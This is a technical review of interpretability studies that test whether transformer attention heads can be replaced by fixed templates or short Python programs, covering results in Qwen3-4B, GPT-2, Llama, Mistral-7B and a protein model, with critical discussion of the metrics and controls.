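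The rise of less than 1% measures how well a model can learn to do without input-dependent routing in a quarter of its heads. It is therefore a poor estimate of how many fixed-pattern heads a trained model contains. The relevant figure for a trained model is 8.2%, and by that standard the least variable quarter of the heads are not all pure templates.

### Freezing heads in Qwen3-4B without further training

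Li and colleagues also tried the method on a larger trained model, Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads. They selected heads by variance, installed the averaged patterns and tested the model without further training. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary attention | 10% frozen | 20% frozen | 30% frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 52.28 | 52.02 | 51.21 | 48.92 |
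| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 74.86 | 75.19 | 74.48 | 73.56 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.43 | 79.63 | 77.61 | 75.72 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 88.65 | 88.65 | 87.96 | 85.44 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 84.46 | 83.33 | 80.49 | 73.12 |
| Mean change in points | | −0.37 | −1.79 | −4.79 |

Freezing the first tenth of the heads barely reduced performance, but freezing more reduced it quickly. Performance fell fastest on BoolQ, where the model has to find the answer in a passage. This would be expected if the heads frozen later include some that retrieve information from particular places.

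The result for 10% is the closest this method comes to identifying heads in a finished language model that work with a constant table, but it lacks a control that deletes the same heads instead of freezing them. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* reports that more than 12% of the heads in pretrained models are inactive on average. If many of the 115 frozen heads in Qwen3-4B were inactive, the model might have done equally well with them deleted. Also, none of the five tasks requires a long lookup.

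### Early, diffuse and chosen early

In the small model, 21 to 24 of the 36 selected heads were in the first four layers, which hold 48 heads. The selection also settled early. The sets chosen at a quarter and at half of training shared 30 or 31 heads, compared with about 13 for random choices with the same number of heads per layer. So a change in which heads were steadiest can't be the main explanation for the growing harm from replacement.

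The selected heads spread their attention widely. Li and colleagues measured this by normalised entropy, which is 0 when a token attends to a single token and 1 when it attends equally to every token it can see. The selected heads averaged 0.837, against 0.678 for other heads in the same layers. The selected heads gave 19.0% of their attention to the most recent 64 tokens, while the other heads gave 40.7%. An even spread would have given those tokens about 2%, so the selected heads still weighted nearby text more heavily. The first token received 0.023% of their attention, less than an even share, so they were not attention sinks.

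The variance score itself is part of the reason. Suppose two heads, one sharp and one diffuse, each attend to completely different tokens in text 1 and text 2. The sharp head puts all its weight on one token in each text. The diffuse head divides its weight equally among 100 tokens in text 1 and 100 others in text 2.

- For the sharp head, the average has two entries of 0.5. In each text, both entries are off by 0.5, so the squares add up to 0.5 per text.
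- For the diffuse head, the average has 200 entries of 0.005. In each text, all of them are off by 0.005, so the squares add up to 0.005 per text.

The diffuse head's score is a hundred times lower, although its routing changed just as completely. So a low variance score can mean either that a head ignores content or that it responds to content but spreads its attention thinly.

Li and colleagues also tried a score that doesn't favour diffuse heads in this way, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions using the ratios between their weights. In the example above, it gives both heads the same value, ln 2. But this score selected worse heads for freezing. In the small model at 4,096 tokens, freezing the heads chosen by divergence raised perplexity by 1.07%, compared with 0.67% for those chosen by variance. In Qwen3-4B, freezing 10%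 of the heads lowered accuracy by 3.27 points when they were chosen by divergence and by 0.37 when they were chosen by variance, even though the heads chosen by variance had a higher divergence from their averages.

This suggests that freezing many of the selected heads does little harm because the exact routing of a diffuse head matters little. Its output is an average over many tokens, and averages over different parts of a text tend to be similar. Diffuseness doesn't explain everything, though. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the variance scores and the harm from freezing each head by itself, and it was still 0.54 after they controlled for layer and entropy.

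The concentration in early layers may not hold for other models. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) reports that attention entropy falls sharply over the first layers of three open models, so attention begins broad and narrows with depth. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes a steady fall in entropy through the layers of OPT-1.3B, but focused early layers and diffuse middle layers in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Selecting heads by variance score in Qwen3-4B gave 37 from the first twelve layers, 31 from the middle twelve and 47 from the last twelve.

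### Random heads, random patterns and deleted heads

Li and colleagues ran several controls at the midpoint of training that help show whether a template works because it captures what the head was doing or because almost any replacement would have worked.

| Heads chosen | What they received | Runs | Rise in perplexity, 25% | Rise in perplexity, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance | Their average patterns | 3 | 0.66% | 2.50% |
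| Lowest variance | Deletion | 3 | 0.81% | 3.03% |
| Random, same number per layer | Their average patterns | 3 | 1.28% | 3.63% |
| Lowest variance | Their average patterns | 1 | 0.662% | 2.649% |
| Lowest variance | Random patterns | 1 | 0.773% | 3.214% |

The single runs used a different batch size and training-data order from the sets of three, so each control is best compared with the average patterns in runs of the same kind.

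The choice of which heads to freeze mattered most at 25%. Freezing randomly chosen heads nearly doubled the drop in performance, even though each frozen head used its own average pattern and each layer had the same number of frozen heads as before. Some heads' computed patterns therefore cannot be adequately replaced by their average.

The template itself mattered much less. Li and colleagues made the random patterns by drawing every number in the lists α and ρ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. These patterns were unrelated to what the heads had learned, yet with 25% of heads frozen they raised perplexity by only 0.11 points more than the averages did. The difference was 0.05 points at 10% and 0.57 at 50%. One reason may be that the random patterns are diffuse too. Their normalised entropy works out at about 0.87 when a token can see some 3,000 others, close to the 0.84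 of the selected heads. Another may be that the value and output weights had 2,500 updates to adjust to the patterns. Hayes and colleagues allowed no such adjustment, and their wrong programs raised perplexity by more than 1,000%.

With 25% of heads selected, deleting them raised perplexity by 0.14 points more than freezing them to their learned averages. At 50%, the difference was 0.54 points. Freezing heads to random patterns gave about the same gaps, so a head with a random template was roughly as useful to the model as no head. The learned averages beat random patterns at every replacement time and rate that Li and colleagues tested. They do capture something, but at 25% they lower perplexity by only 0.1 to 0.15 points compared with either alternative.

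The details of the averages seem to matter even less. In one version, Li and colleagues kept training α and ρ after the replacement. This lowered perplexity by only 0.01% and made updates about 12% slower.

Comparing models at equal training time favours deletion, because deletion saves more computation. In that comparison, the models with a quarter of their heads deleted finished 0.11% above ordinary attention, with a standard error of 0.17 points, so they were not measurably worse.

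A stronger control used a method designed for deletion. It multiplies each head's output by a gate that is set to 1, and calculates from the gradient how much the loss would change if the gate moved slightly. It then deletes the heads with the smallest effects. In the models that had already completed 5,000 updates, the results after 2,500 more were as follows:

| Treatment of a quarter of the heads | Rise in perplexity, equal text | Rise in perplexity, equal time |
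|---|---|---|
| Lowest variance, frozen | 1.60% | 1.48% |
| Lowest variance, deleted | 2.02% | 1.74% |
| Smallest gradient effect, deleted | 1.34% | 1.05% |

Gradient-based deletion did better than freezing under both conditions. About 20 of the 36 heads it removed were also among those with the lowest variance. In the billion-parameter model, freezing did better, with a rise of 0.51% compared with 0.67% for gradient-based deletion, but that was a single run.

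The two methods acted on different heads, so this comparison doesn't show that templates are useless. On the same heads, freezing beat deletion by 0.42 points with equal text, three times its advantage at the midpoint. The template appears to help more when the model has come to depend on the heads and has less opportunity to adapt. But deleting a quarter of a model's heads can raise perplexity about as much as freezing a quarter, so a small rise after freezing is weak evidence that the heads were following a template.

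Another run supports the idea that models learn to do without these heads. Li and colleagues deleted the lowest-variance heads from a model, then trained a new model with the resulting layout from the start. Its perplexity was 22.68, compared with 23.05 when they deleted the same heads after 5,000 updates. Ordinary models averaged 22.56.

### Recall with more pairs than in training

The most surprising result is on lookup, which models with only constant patterns can't do. The task, multi-query associative recall, resembles the retrieval task that Dong and colleagues used, but each text contains queries for several keys. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) explains that the key-value pairs are random, so the model can't memorise them in training.

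Li and colleagues took the late-intervention models from the equal-time comparison and trained them for 1,500 updates on 512-token texts with eight pairs. They then tested them on texts of the same length with more pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three pretraining seeds.

| Pairs | Ordinary attention | Lowest variance, frozen | Lowest variance, deleted | Smallest gradient effect, deleted |
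|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| 16 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 85.4 | 80.8 |
| 32 | 47.5 | 70.8 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| 64 | 26.2 | 54.4 | 29.0 | 26.6 |

With 64 pairs, the models with frozen heads were right about twice as often as any of the others. Three quarters of their heads still computed their own patterns and could do the lookup. The frozen heads seem to have helped, since these models also beat the ones with heads deleted. Perhaps they supplied a steady mixture of the surrounding text that the other heads could rely on. It is harder to explain why the ordinary models did no better than the ones with heads deleted, since they had all the same heads and none were frozen.

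The advantage was also unreliable. With 64 pairs, the standard error for the frozen models was 8.7 points. Models whose heads were frozen at the midpoint instead reached 28.3% accuracy, against 23.5% for ordinary attention, a gap within the range of the errors. On longer texts with the number of pairs kept at eight, gradient-based deletion did best, with 91.4% at 4,096 tokens against 89.7% for freezing.

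Li and colleagues also froze heads in an ordinary model that had already learned the task. Immediately afterwards, the model with frozen heads scored 48.8% on 32 pairs, the intact model scored 47.1%, and a model with the same heads deleted scored 60.8%. The order changed repeatedly as training continued. The intact model went from 47% to 62% and then down to 45% within 500 updates, so accuracy seems to be very unstable when a model is tested on more pairs than it was trained on.

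The models here were trained on only eight pairs, and the test measured how well that training carried over to more, so the low scores of ordinary attention do not show a limit on what it can recall. *Voltic* (2026) describes a transformer that failed on harder versions of the task under one training recipe but recovered much of its accuracy when training started with an easier version.

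## Attention heads rewritten as short Python programs

A program can describe a head that attends to commas because, unlike a constant table, it reads the text before filling in the weights. Hayes and colleagues had a language model write such programs for every head in four trained models: BERT-base (144 heads), GPT-2-small (144), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3.2-3B (672). They then ran the models with programs replacing some heads' own attention patterns. They didn't train the models further, so the other weights couldn't adapt to the change.

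### From recorded patterns to code

Hayes and colleagues worked through the following steps for each head:

1. They ran the model on texts from TinyStories, a collection of short and very simple stories, and recorded the head's patterns.
2. They kept the strongest 2.5% of the weights and listed them as pairs of tokens in a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, wrote a Python function that takes only the text and returns a complete attention pattern.
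4. They compared the function's patterns with the real ones, showed Claude the texts on which it had done best and worst, and asked for one revision.
5. They kept whichever version matched the head better on texts held back for this purpose.

They ranked programs in these steps by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the real and predicted patterns, which averages each pattern's Kullback–Leibler divergence from their midpoint. They generated fewer than 4,000 candidates for about $150 and kept 1,664, one for each head.

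The programs could call spaCy and NLTK, two libraries for analysing language. An early example, from the project page *Filtering Attention Heads through Automable Interpretability Experiments* by Hayes, Andreas and Li, makes each word attend to the words it is grammatically linked to. The function is about fifteen lines long, but it relies on a trained model in spaCy to find the links, so the rule is less simple than it looks. The function still doesn't need the head's query and key weights.

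### A punctuation program run by hand

The same project page has a program for heads that attend to punctuation. The original looks for punctuation later in the text, which is possible only in a model like BERT. This shortened version looks backwards instead, so that it also suits models like GPT-2:

```python
def punctuation(tokens):
    n = len(tokens)
    A = np.zeros((n, n))
    for i in range(n):
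        marks = [j for j in range(i) if tokens[j] in ".,;:!?"]
        if marks:
            A[i, marks] = 1 / len(marks)
        else:
            A[i, i] = 1
    return A
```

The function starts with a table of zeros and fills in one row for each token. If punctuation comes before the token, the function divides the token's attention equally among those marks. Otherwise the token attends to itself. The text "Well, Sam, run" has five tokens. "Well" and the first comma have no punctuation before them, so each attends to itself. "Sam" and the second comma each have one comma before them and give it all their attention. The last token, "run", has two commas before it and gives each a weight of 0.5.

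| | Well | , | Sam | , | run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| , | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sam | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| , | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| run | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A different text would produce a different table, which is what makes this a rule and not a template.

The original program counts any token that contains a punctuation character as punctuation. BERT puts hash signs in front of the later pieces of a split word and writes its special tokens in square brackets, so in BERT the program would also attend to those pieces and to the separator at the end. Many BERT heads do attend to the separator, so this mistake could easily improve the program's match with a head. A good match therefore doesn't guarantee that the rule a reader sees in the code produced it.

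### Intersection over union

Hayes and colleagues report their final results as intersection over union, or IoU. For a real pattern A and a program's pattern Â, it is

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

where both sums run over every pair of tokens. The score is 1 if the patterns are identical and 0 if they never give weight to the same pair.

Suppose a head produces the weights in the second column below on "Well, Sam, run". A row's overlap is the sum, across positions, of the smaller of the two weights.

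| Token | Head's own weights | Overlap with the punctuation program | Overlap with "always the first token" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| , | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sam | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| , | 0.2, 0.6, 0, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| run | 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Each pattern has five rows that each sum to one, so the smaller and larger weights together add up to 10. The punctuation program scores 3.6 / 6.4, or 56%, and the first-token program scores 2.2 / 7.8, or 28%. A program that puts a share m of the attention in the right place scores m / (2 − m). This makes IoU a fairly strict measure, since a program with two thirds of its attention in the right place scores 50%, and one with 88% in the right place scores 79%.

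On held-out stories, the best program for each head had a mean score of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3.2-3B. The scores for BERT were much lower. Hayes and colleagues think that patterns are harder to capture in a model where tokens can attend in both directions.

Hayes and colleagues tried every program in the library on every head, and programs written for other heads often matched a head better than the one Claude had written for it. So some of the programs are general enough to describe several heads, and part of the high score comes from having hundreds of programs to choose from.

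### The score of a program that always picks the first token

Hayes and colleagues compared their programs with three simple baselines. One sends each token's attention to a random token, one sends all attention to the same random token, and one spreads attention evenly. The programs did far better than all three. But none of the baselines always attends to the first token, which is the obvious simple rule for a model like GPT-2 because attention sinks are usually there.

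We can estimate how well this rule would do from the formula above, which gives a score of a / (2 − a) for a head whose average weight on the first token is a. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2-small, on ordinary web text. If every head gave it exactly 52%, the rule would score 0.52 / 1.48, or 35%, on every head. If 52% of the heads gave it all their attention and the rest gave it none, the mean score would be 52%. Any other distribution with the same average would give a mean score between these two.

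If the two versions of GPT-2 are alike in this respect, a program that never reads the text would thus achieve between half and three quarters of the 69% that Hayes and colleagues report for GPT-2-small. It might do better on TinyStories, because the stories are short and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that sinks tend to weaken as texts get longer.

IoU also counts all attention equally, whether or not it moves anything useful. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to a name that it looks up. A program that puts all its attention on the first token scores 67% on this head, close to the average for GPT-2, but misses the lookup. Since the first token's value vector usually contributes little, the missing 20% may be the only part of the pattern that matters.

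Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise from GPT-2 to Llama because larger models have more specialised heads, which are easier to describe. Sinks may also help explain the rise. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that strong sinks become more common as models get larger in the Llama 3.1 family, from 46% of heads at 8 billion parameters to 78% at 405 billion. If smaller models follow the same trend, the first-token rule alone would score higher in the larger ones. The number of available programs could also contribute. Hayes and colleagues describe choosing each program from those written for the same model, which would give a GPT-2 head 144 options and a TinyLlama head 704.

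### Running the models on programs

To test whether the programs could replace the heads, and not just produce similar attention patterns, Hayes and colleagues put them into the running models. They replaced heads in order of IoU, starting with the best match, and measured perplexity on TinyStories as they went.

They report that replacing 25% of the heads with programs raised perplexity by only 16%. They present this as their best result, not an average over the models. A quarter of the heads is 36 in GPT-2 and 168 in Llama-3.2-3B. The replaced heads are the ones the programs describe best, so the figure can't be extended to the other three quarters.

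Hayes and colleagues installed single programs in single heads and found that programs with higher IoU scores did less harm to perplexity, with a rank correlation stronger than 0.9 in magnitude in every model. Some of that correlation must come from very bad matches, since the pairs included programs that didn't suit the head at all. The result shows that IoU can separate harmful programs from harmless ones, but not that a harmless program has captured useful routing, because a program for an idle head is harmless too.

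A position-based baseline that Hayes and colleagues installed in the same way did far more harm than the programs. This baseline is easy to beat, though, because a wrong pattern can do more harm than removing the head.

The 16% rise is larger than the 8.2% that Li and colleagues measured when they gave a quarter of their small model's heads constant tables without further training. The models and texts were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, programs that respond to the text had no obvious advantage over constant tables. An averaged table copies a head's typical weights precisely, while Claude had to infer a rule from a short list of the strongest weights and choose round numbers for it.

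Hayes and colleagues also tested the altered models on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science, everyday physics, social situations, and causes and effects. In all four models, performance didn't fall significantly until they had replaced more than 30–40% of the heads. These questions are unlike TinyStories, so the programs evidently didn't depend on peculiarities of children's stories.

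This result is too weak to support Hayes and colleagues' conclusion that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads. Some models answered slightly better after the first replacements, which Hayes and colleagues suggest resembles the effect of pruning. If removing a head's influence can improve the score, an unchanged score doesn't show that a program does what the head did. Most of the questions are also short and depend more on general knowledge than on finding information in a long text. When Li and colleagues froze 30% of the heads in Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell by about 11 points on questions about a passage but by only one to five on the other tasks.

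Not all of the replaced heads are rule-describable either. Claude sorted the programs into six categories, and a large share of GPT-2's heads fell into the category for attending mainly to the first token. If a program does nothing else, its pattern is the same for every text, so its head is either fixed-pattern or idle. Some programs in this category treat certain tokens differently, but the categories don't separate them from the rest.

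### Where the programs fit badly

Hayes and colleagues write that a substantial fraction of heads score below 40%. In GPT-2, the early layers are generally harder to describe than the later ones. First-token programs are still the most common best match there, which may often be only because the other programs fit even worse. Programs based on grammar become more common in the middle layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the poorly described heads are scattered through the whole model. Hayes and colleagues call this model's scores "generally moderate" compared with GPT-2's, which is hard to reconcile with Llama's higher mean of 79%.

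The weak results in GPT-2's early layers contrast with those of Li and colleagues, whose steadiest heads were mostly in the first four layers of a model of the same size. Those heads spread their attention over many tokens and largely ignored the first one. An averaged table can copy that pattern, but Claude saw only the strongest 2.5% of the weights, which give little information about a head that has no strong weights. The two methods may therefore succeed on quite different heads.

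TinyStories may also hide behaviour that appears only in other kinds of text. In Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, Anthropic researchers describe a tool for viewing a head's attention across a wide range of texts, and use it on Claude Haiku 3.5. One early head already had a known job. It attends from each line break to the previous one, which helps the model to keep track of line width. The tool revealed two more behaviours:

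- The model splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
- It splits long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the head again attends from the later piece to the earlier one.

A program with three branches could describe most of what this head does. A program written from texts without dates would lack the branch for years but still match the head well on those texts. Even the obvious rule for years is slightly wrong. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They had not noticed this limit in the individual examples.

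Heads in the middle layers were harder to describe. One of them appears to attend to the item that doesn't belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all are in one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. A program could reproduce this with a list of countries and their cities.

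In ordinary text the same head behaved less predictably. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. Luger and colleagues traced this to an earlier head, which had moved information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the vector for "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The head is content-dependent in the strict sense, because nothing in the visible text explains why it attends to "a". A program would have to work out what the earlier head had written there, which would mean simulating part of the model.

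### Do the same programs fit different models?

A program that fitted heads in several models would be direct evidence that the models share a routing rule. This should be easy to test because the programs contain no weights. The functions on the project page take a sentence and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so they can produce attention patterns for any model that has a tokenizer. In 2025, Hayes and colleagues listed studying whether the same programs appear in different models among their next steps.

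Their later results give only a partial answer. Hayes and colleagues found the same basic types of program in the earliest layers of all four models: some based on position, others attending to an anchor such as the first token. They conclude that basic routing is largely the same at every size they tested. But finding the same types of program is weaker evidence for this than finding the same programs, especially when a type is as broad as "attends mainly to the first token". Two sink heads would both fit that description even if everything useful in their patterns were different. A stronger test would be to install a program written for a GPT-2 head in a Llama head and compare the damage with the damage from deleting the Llama head. Hayes and colleagues don't report such a test.

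### What a head does with the token it attends to

Suppose a program perfectly predicts that a head attends to "France" whenever the text mentions it. One such head might make "Paris" a more likely next word, another might make "French" more likely, and a third might make "France" less likely to appear again. All three would have the same attention pattern and the same program, but different value and output weights.

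Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, developed a method called MAPS that reads this part of a head directly from its weights. Write E for the table that turns tokens into vectors at the start of the model, W_VO for the product of the head's value and output weights, and U for the matrix that turns vectors into scores for the next token. Then

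M = E W_VO U

has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for "France" and "Paris" estimates how much the head raises the score of "Paris" when it attends to "France". No text is involved, and neither are the query and key weights.

To test a head for a function, such as naming a country's capital, Elhelo and Geva collect pairs like France–Paris and Egypt–Cairo. The head's score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the k highest entries in the first token's row, with k = 10 for most functions and models. If the right capital is in the top ten for 30 of 40 countries, the score is 75%. They count a head as having the function if it scores at least 15%. For suppression, they apply the same test to the lowest entries.

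They applied 20 such tests to six models and checked the results by deleting heads. In Pythia-12B, accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 97% to zero when they deleted the heads that scored highest for that function. Deleting the same number of other heads left it at 95%, and accuracy on unrelated tasks barely changed. The effects were often smaller in Llama 3.1, but still usually larger than the effects of deleting control heads.

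Between 20% and 36% of the heads with an identified function suppressed at least one kind of word. Earlier researchers found an example in GPT-2-small, using sentences where the model must decide which of two people receives something. Name-mover heads and anti-name-mover heads both attend to a name, but name-movers make the model more likely to repeat it, while anti-name-movers make it less likely. The program "attend to the name" would therefore be correct for both.

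Luger and colleagues describe a head with the opposite combination, complicated routing and a simple output. It is a loose kind of induction head that works on rhyme. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because the two words share a vowel sound. It then copies the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. MAPS might describe the copying quite well, but it would not show the rhyme.

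Elhelo and Geva also used GPT-4o to look for a function in each head's strongest entries, without giving it a list to choose from. It found one in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B. The share was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last layers. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a function. Some functions also depend on context. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for turning a word into its last letter correlated at 0.67 with the heads' output when they could attend only to the word itself, but at 0.36 with ordinary attention.

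MAPS also gives some evidence that separately trained models develop heads with similar effects, since the highest score for each function was similar across models from different families. These scores can be compared because M describes a head in terms of words, while W_VO makes sense only in its own model's encoding. MAPS can't show whether those heads also attend to the same tokens.

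## What the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend to

Li et al. and Hayes et al. replaced heads' routing to estimate how many heads can do without their own. Oskin instead recorded where attention went in an unmodified Mistral-7B. He ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels, took every head's attention weights for 102,400 of the tokens, and sorted the weights by the attended token's position in the text. This describes the model's normal routing, but it doesn't test whether a template could replace that routing.

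### Setting the sinks aside

Sinks received about 60% of all attention, and the share ranged from 35–39% in some layers to 84% in another. Oskin counted these tokens as sinks and left them out of all his other figures:

- the special token that opens every text
- the first 64 positions of the passage
- every line break
- any other token that took more than 5% of the passage's attention

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains that the first token's value vector is close to zero, so attending to it adds little to a head's output. In an early layer of Mistral-7B, the opening token and the first line break, both attention sinks, have residual-stream vectors more than 600 times as long as the median token's.

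Later line breaks, however, have vectors of ordinary length, so Oskin's definition probably counts some tokens as sinks that aren't. The line-width and rhyming heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 both usefully attend to line breaks, and a census under Oskin's rules would discard that attention.

### Where the rest of the attention goes

The table gives each category's share of the attention that remains.

| Attended token | Share |
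|---|---|
| The token itself | 7.2% |
| 1 token back | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content word, 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function word, 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5% |
| Number or formatting token | 3.2% |
| Matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% |
| Induction: the token after the current token's last occurrence | 1.7% |
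| Induction, matched on the model's internal state | 1.7% |
| Copying: an earlier occurrence of the current token | 1.5% |
| Copying: the token before that occurrence | 1.0% |

The first five rows add up to 52.5%, so about half of the non-sink attention goes to tokens within 64 tokens. If a token halfway through a passage spread its attention evenly, only about 6% would go to tokens that close. With sinks included, nearby tokens receive roughly 21% of all attention and distant content words about 7%.

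Distant function words, such as articles and commas, may effectively be sinks. The heads that attend to them most are in the first layer. When Oskin used those heads to help predict the next word, they helped less than any rule he had built without attention.

These shares apply to fiction in short windows. Oskin notes that the shares for distant content and sinks depend on the window's length. Code or a list of names would presumably need more lookup than a novel.

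### Counting attention and counting heads

Oskin also ranked the categories within each head. Distant content words came first in 490 of the 1,024 heads, although they get less than a fifth of the attention overall. The previous token came first in 214 heads, tokens 17–64 positions earlier in 208, and the token itself in 69. The other categories came first in only 43 heads combined.

This is mainly because the census divides nearby attention into several categories but puts all distant content words into one. A head whose attention matched the table above exactly would count as a distant-content head, because distant content words are the largest single entry at 18.4%, even though more than half of its attention would stay within 64 tokens. Tokens 2–8 back have almost as large a share but were the largest category in very few heads. Oskin may have ranked those seven distances separately,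 which would divide nearby attention even further.

The head count also weights every head equally, regardless of how much attention it places outside the sinks. Half of all non-sink attention comes from 323 heads, and the 164 heads with the least contribute 5% of it.

A head's top category describes it only weakly. In the median head, that category holds 23% of the non-sink attention, and Oskin found just one head that was nearly pure. When he merged the nearby categories, 191 heads (19%) were almost entirely local, and these are the obvious place to look for fixed patterns.

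### How much of the distant reading a text rule can match

Some of the distant attention clearly depends on content. Oskin picked sixteen heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word and turned them into a prediction rule that finds the occurrence they attend to and copies the word that followed it. He added the rule to a simple forecaster based on word counts and tested it on novels he hadn't used to choose the heads. The rule raised the forecaster's agreement with Mistral's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points.

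He then used simple text rules to choose the occurrence instead. One rule was to pick the occurrence with the longest run of matching words before it. The best rule gained just under one point, so a short program could provide somewhat more than half of the heads' gain.

The rest is harder to reduce to a rule. Oskin looked at cases where the heads were right and the longest-match rule was wrong. In about four fifths of them, the word before the occurrence the heads selected differed from the word before the current one. The heads usually selected a passage about the same scene or person, which a program would have to recognise from the meaning. Little overlap is almost guaranteed in these cases, because the rule had already taken the occurrence with the most, but they still show that the heads use something the rule doesn't.

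### Why nearby attention can still depend on content

Distance alone doesn't show whether the local half of the attention is positional or the distant part is content-dependent. When the line-width head links "776" to "1" in "1776", the two tokens are always adjacent, but the head makes the link only for certain tokens. A census would count this as attention to the previous token, but a template that always attends to the previous token would be wrong for most other text.

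Position and content both enter the score that a head gives to a pair of tokens. Mistral-7B and many other models use rotary position embeddings, usually called RoPE. The model groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position i and a key at position j, one pair of numbers contributes

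|q| |k| cos(φ − θ(i − j))

to the score. Here |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two arrows, φ is the angle between them before rotation, and θ is the rotation per token. The lengths and φ come from the token vectors, so they can vary with content. The term θ(i − j) depends only on distance.

Suppose θ and φ are both 1 radian. The cosine is then 1 for the previous token but 0.54 for the current token and the token two back. If the lengths and φ are the same for every token, this pair of numbers favours the previous token whatever the text is. If φ changes from token to token, the position it favours changes too.

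In Mistral-7B, the fastest of a head's 64 pairs makes a full turn every six tokens, and the slowest every five million. A slow pair hardly turns within an ordinary text, so it is better suited to matching content. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) cites evidence from Google's Gemma-7B that positional heads use the fast rotations, while the slow rotations carry semantic information.

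Some tests separate the influence of position from that of content. When Oskin shifted the positions of distant tokens by up to 64 places, the scores they received stayed flat in 391 of Mistral's heads. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) describes removing the part of the rotation that distinguishes forward from backward, and finds that heads which route by position depend on it. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) uses only the weights to calculate the ratio of the size of a head's positional term to that of its content term. A ratio of zero guarantees that distance does not affect the scores within the range sampled. A head with a high ratio could use position but may still ignore it on a given text.

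### Swapping the rotation in a protein model

The clearest way to separate the influence of position from that of content is to give a head the rotation for a different position and keep the content the same. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, did this in ESM2-8M, a small model that reads proteins as strings of amino acids and fills in hidden ones. Proteins typically begin with the amino acid methionine. When Jedryszek and Crook hid the first amino acid, the model predicted methionine in 57 of 63 test sequences, many of them shuffled or random. It never predicted methionine when they hid an amino acid further along in those 57 sequences.

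A head in the last layer produces the prediction by attending from the hidden position to a special start token, which holds a signal for methionine. This attention is strong only when earlier heads have written the right information into the hidden token's vector.

Jedryszek and Crook hid an amino acid inside the sequence and, in selected heads, replaced its rotation with the one for the first position. When they swapped the rotation only in the last-layer head, the model predicted methionine in 0.7% of cases. They then searched for the earlier heads where the swap helped most and added them one at a time. With twelve of these heads included, the model predicted methionine in 79.3% of cases.

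They also measured how much of each head's preference for the start token came from the rotation. Suppose a head gives the start token a weight of 0.8 when the first amino acid is hidden and 0.1 when a later one is. The rotation explains 100% of the difference if the swap raises the 0.1 to 0.8, and 10% if the swap raises it only to 0.17.

Most of the twelve earlier heads were almost purely positional by this measure, but one in the fourth layer was only 10% positional. The last-layer head also depended mainly on the output of earlier heads. The search still chose the fourth-layer head third, and adding it raised the methionine rate from 20.7% to 40.7%. A head can therefore respond mostly to content and still have a positional part that the model needs.

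The high proportion of positional heads among the twelve can't be generalised to other heads, because the search picked heads where swapping rotations helped, which favours positional ones. The twelve also come from a model with 120 heads and were tested on a single prediction. But the same method could show which of Mistral's 191 local heads ignore content, which Oskin's test couldn't determine because he moved only distant tokens.

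### Inactive heads

The protein model is also evidence that attention to the first token can affect the output. The last-layer head attends almost entirely to the start token, as a sink would, but that token supplies the answer. When Jedryszek and Crook blocked only that attention, the effect was nearly the same as deleting the whole head.

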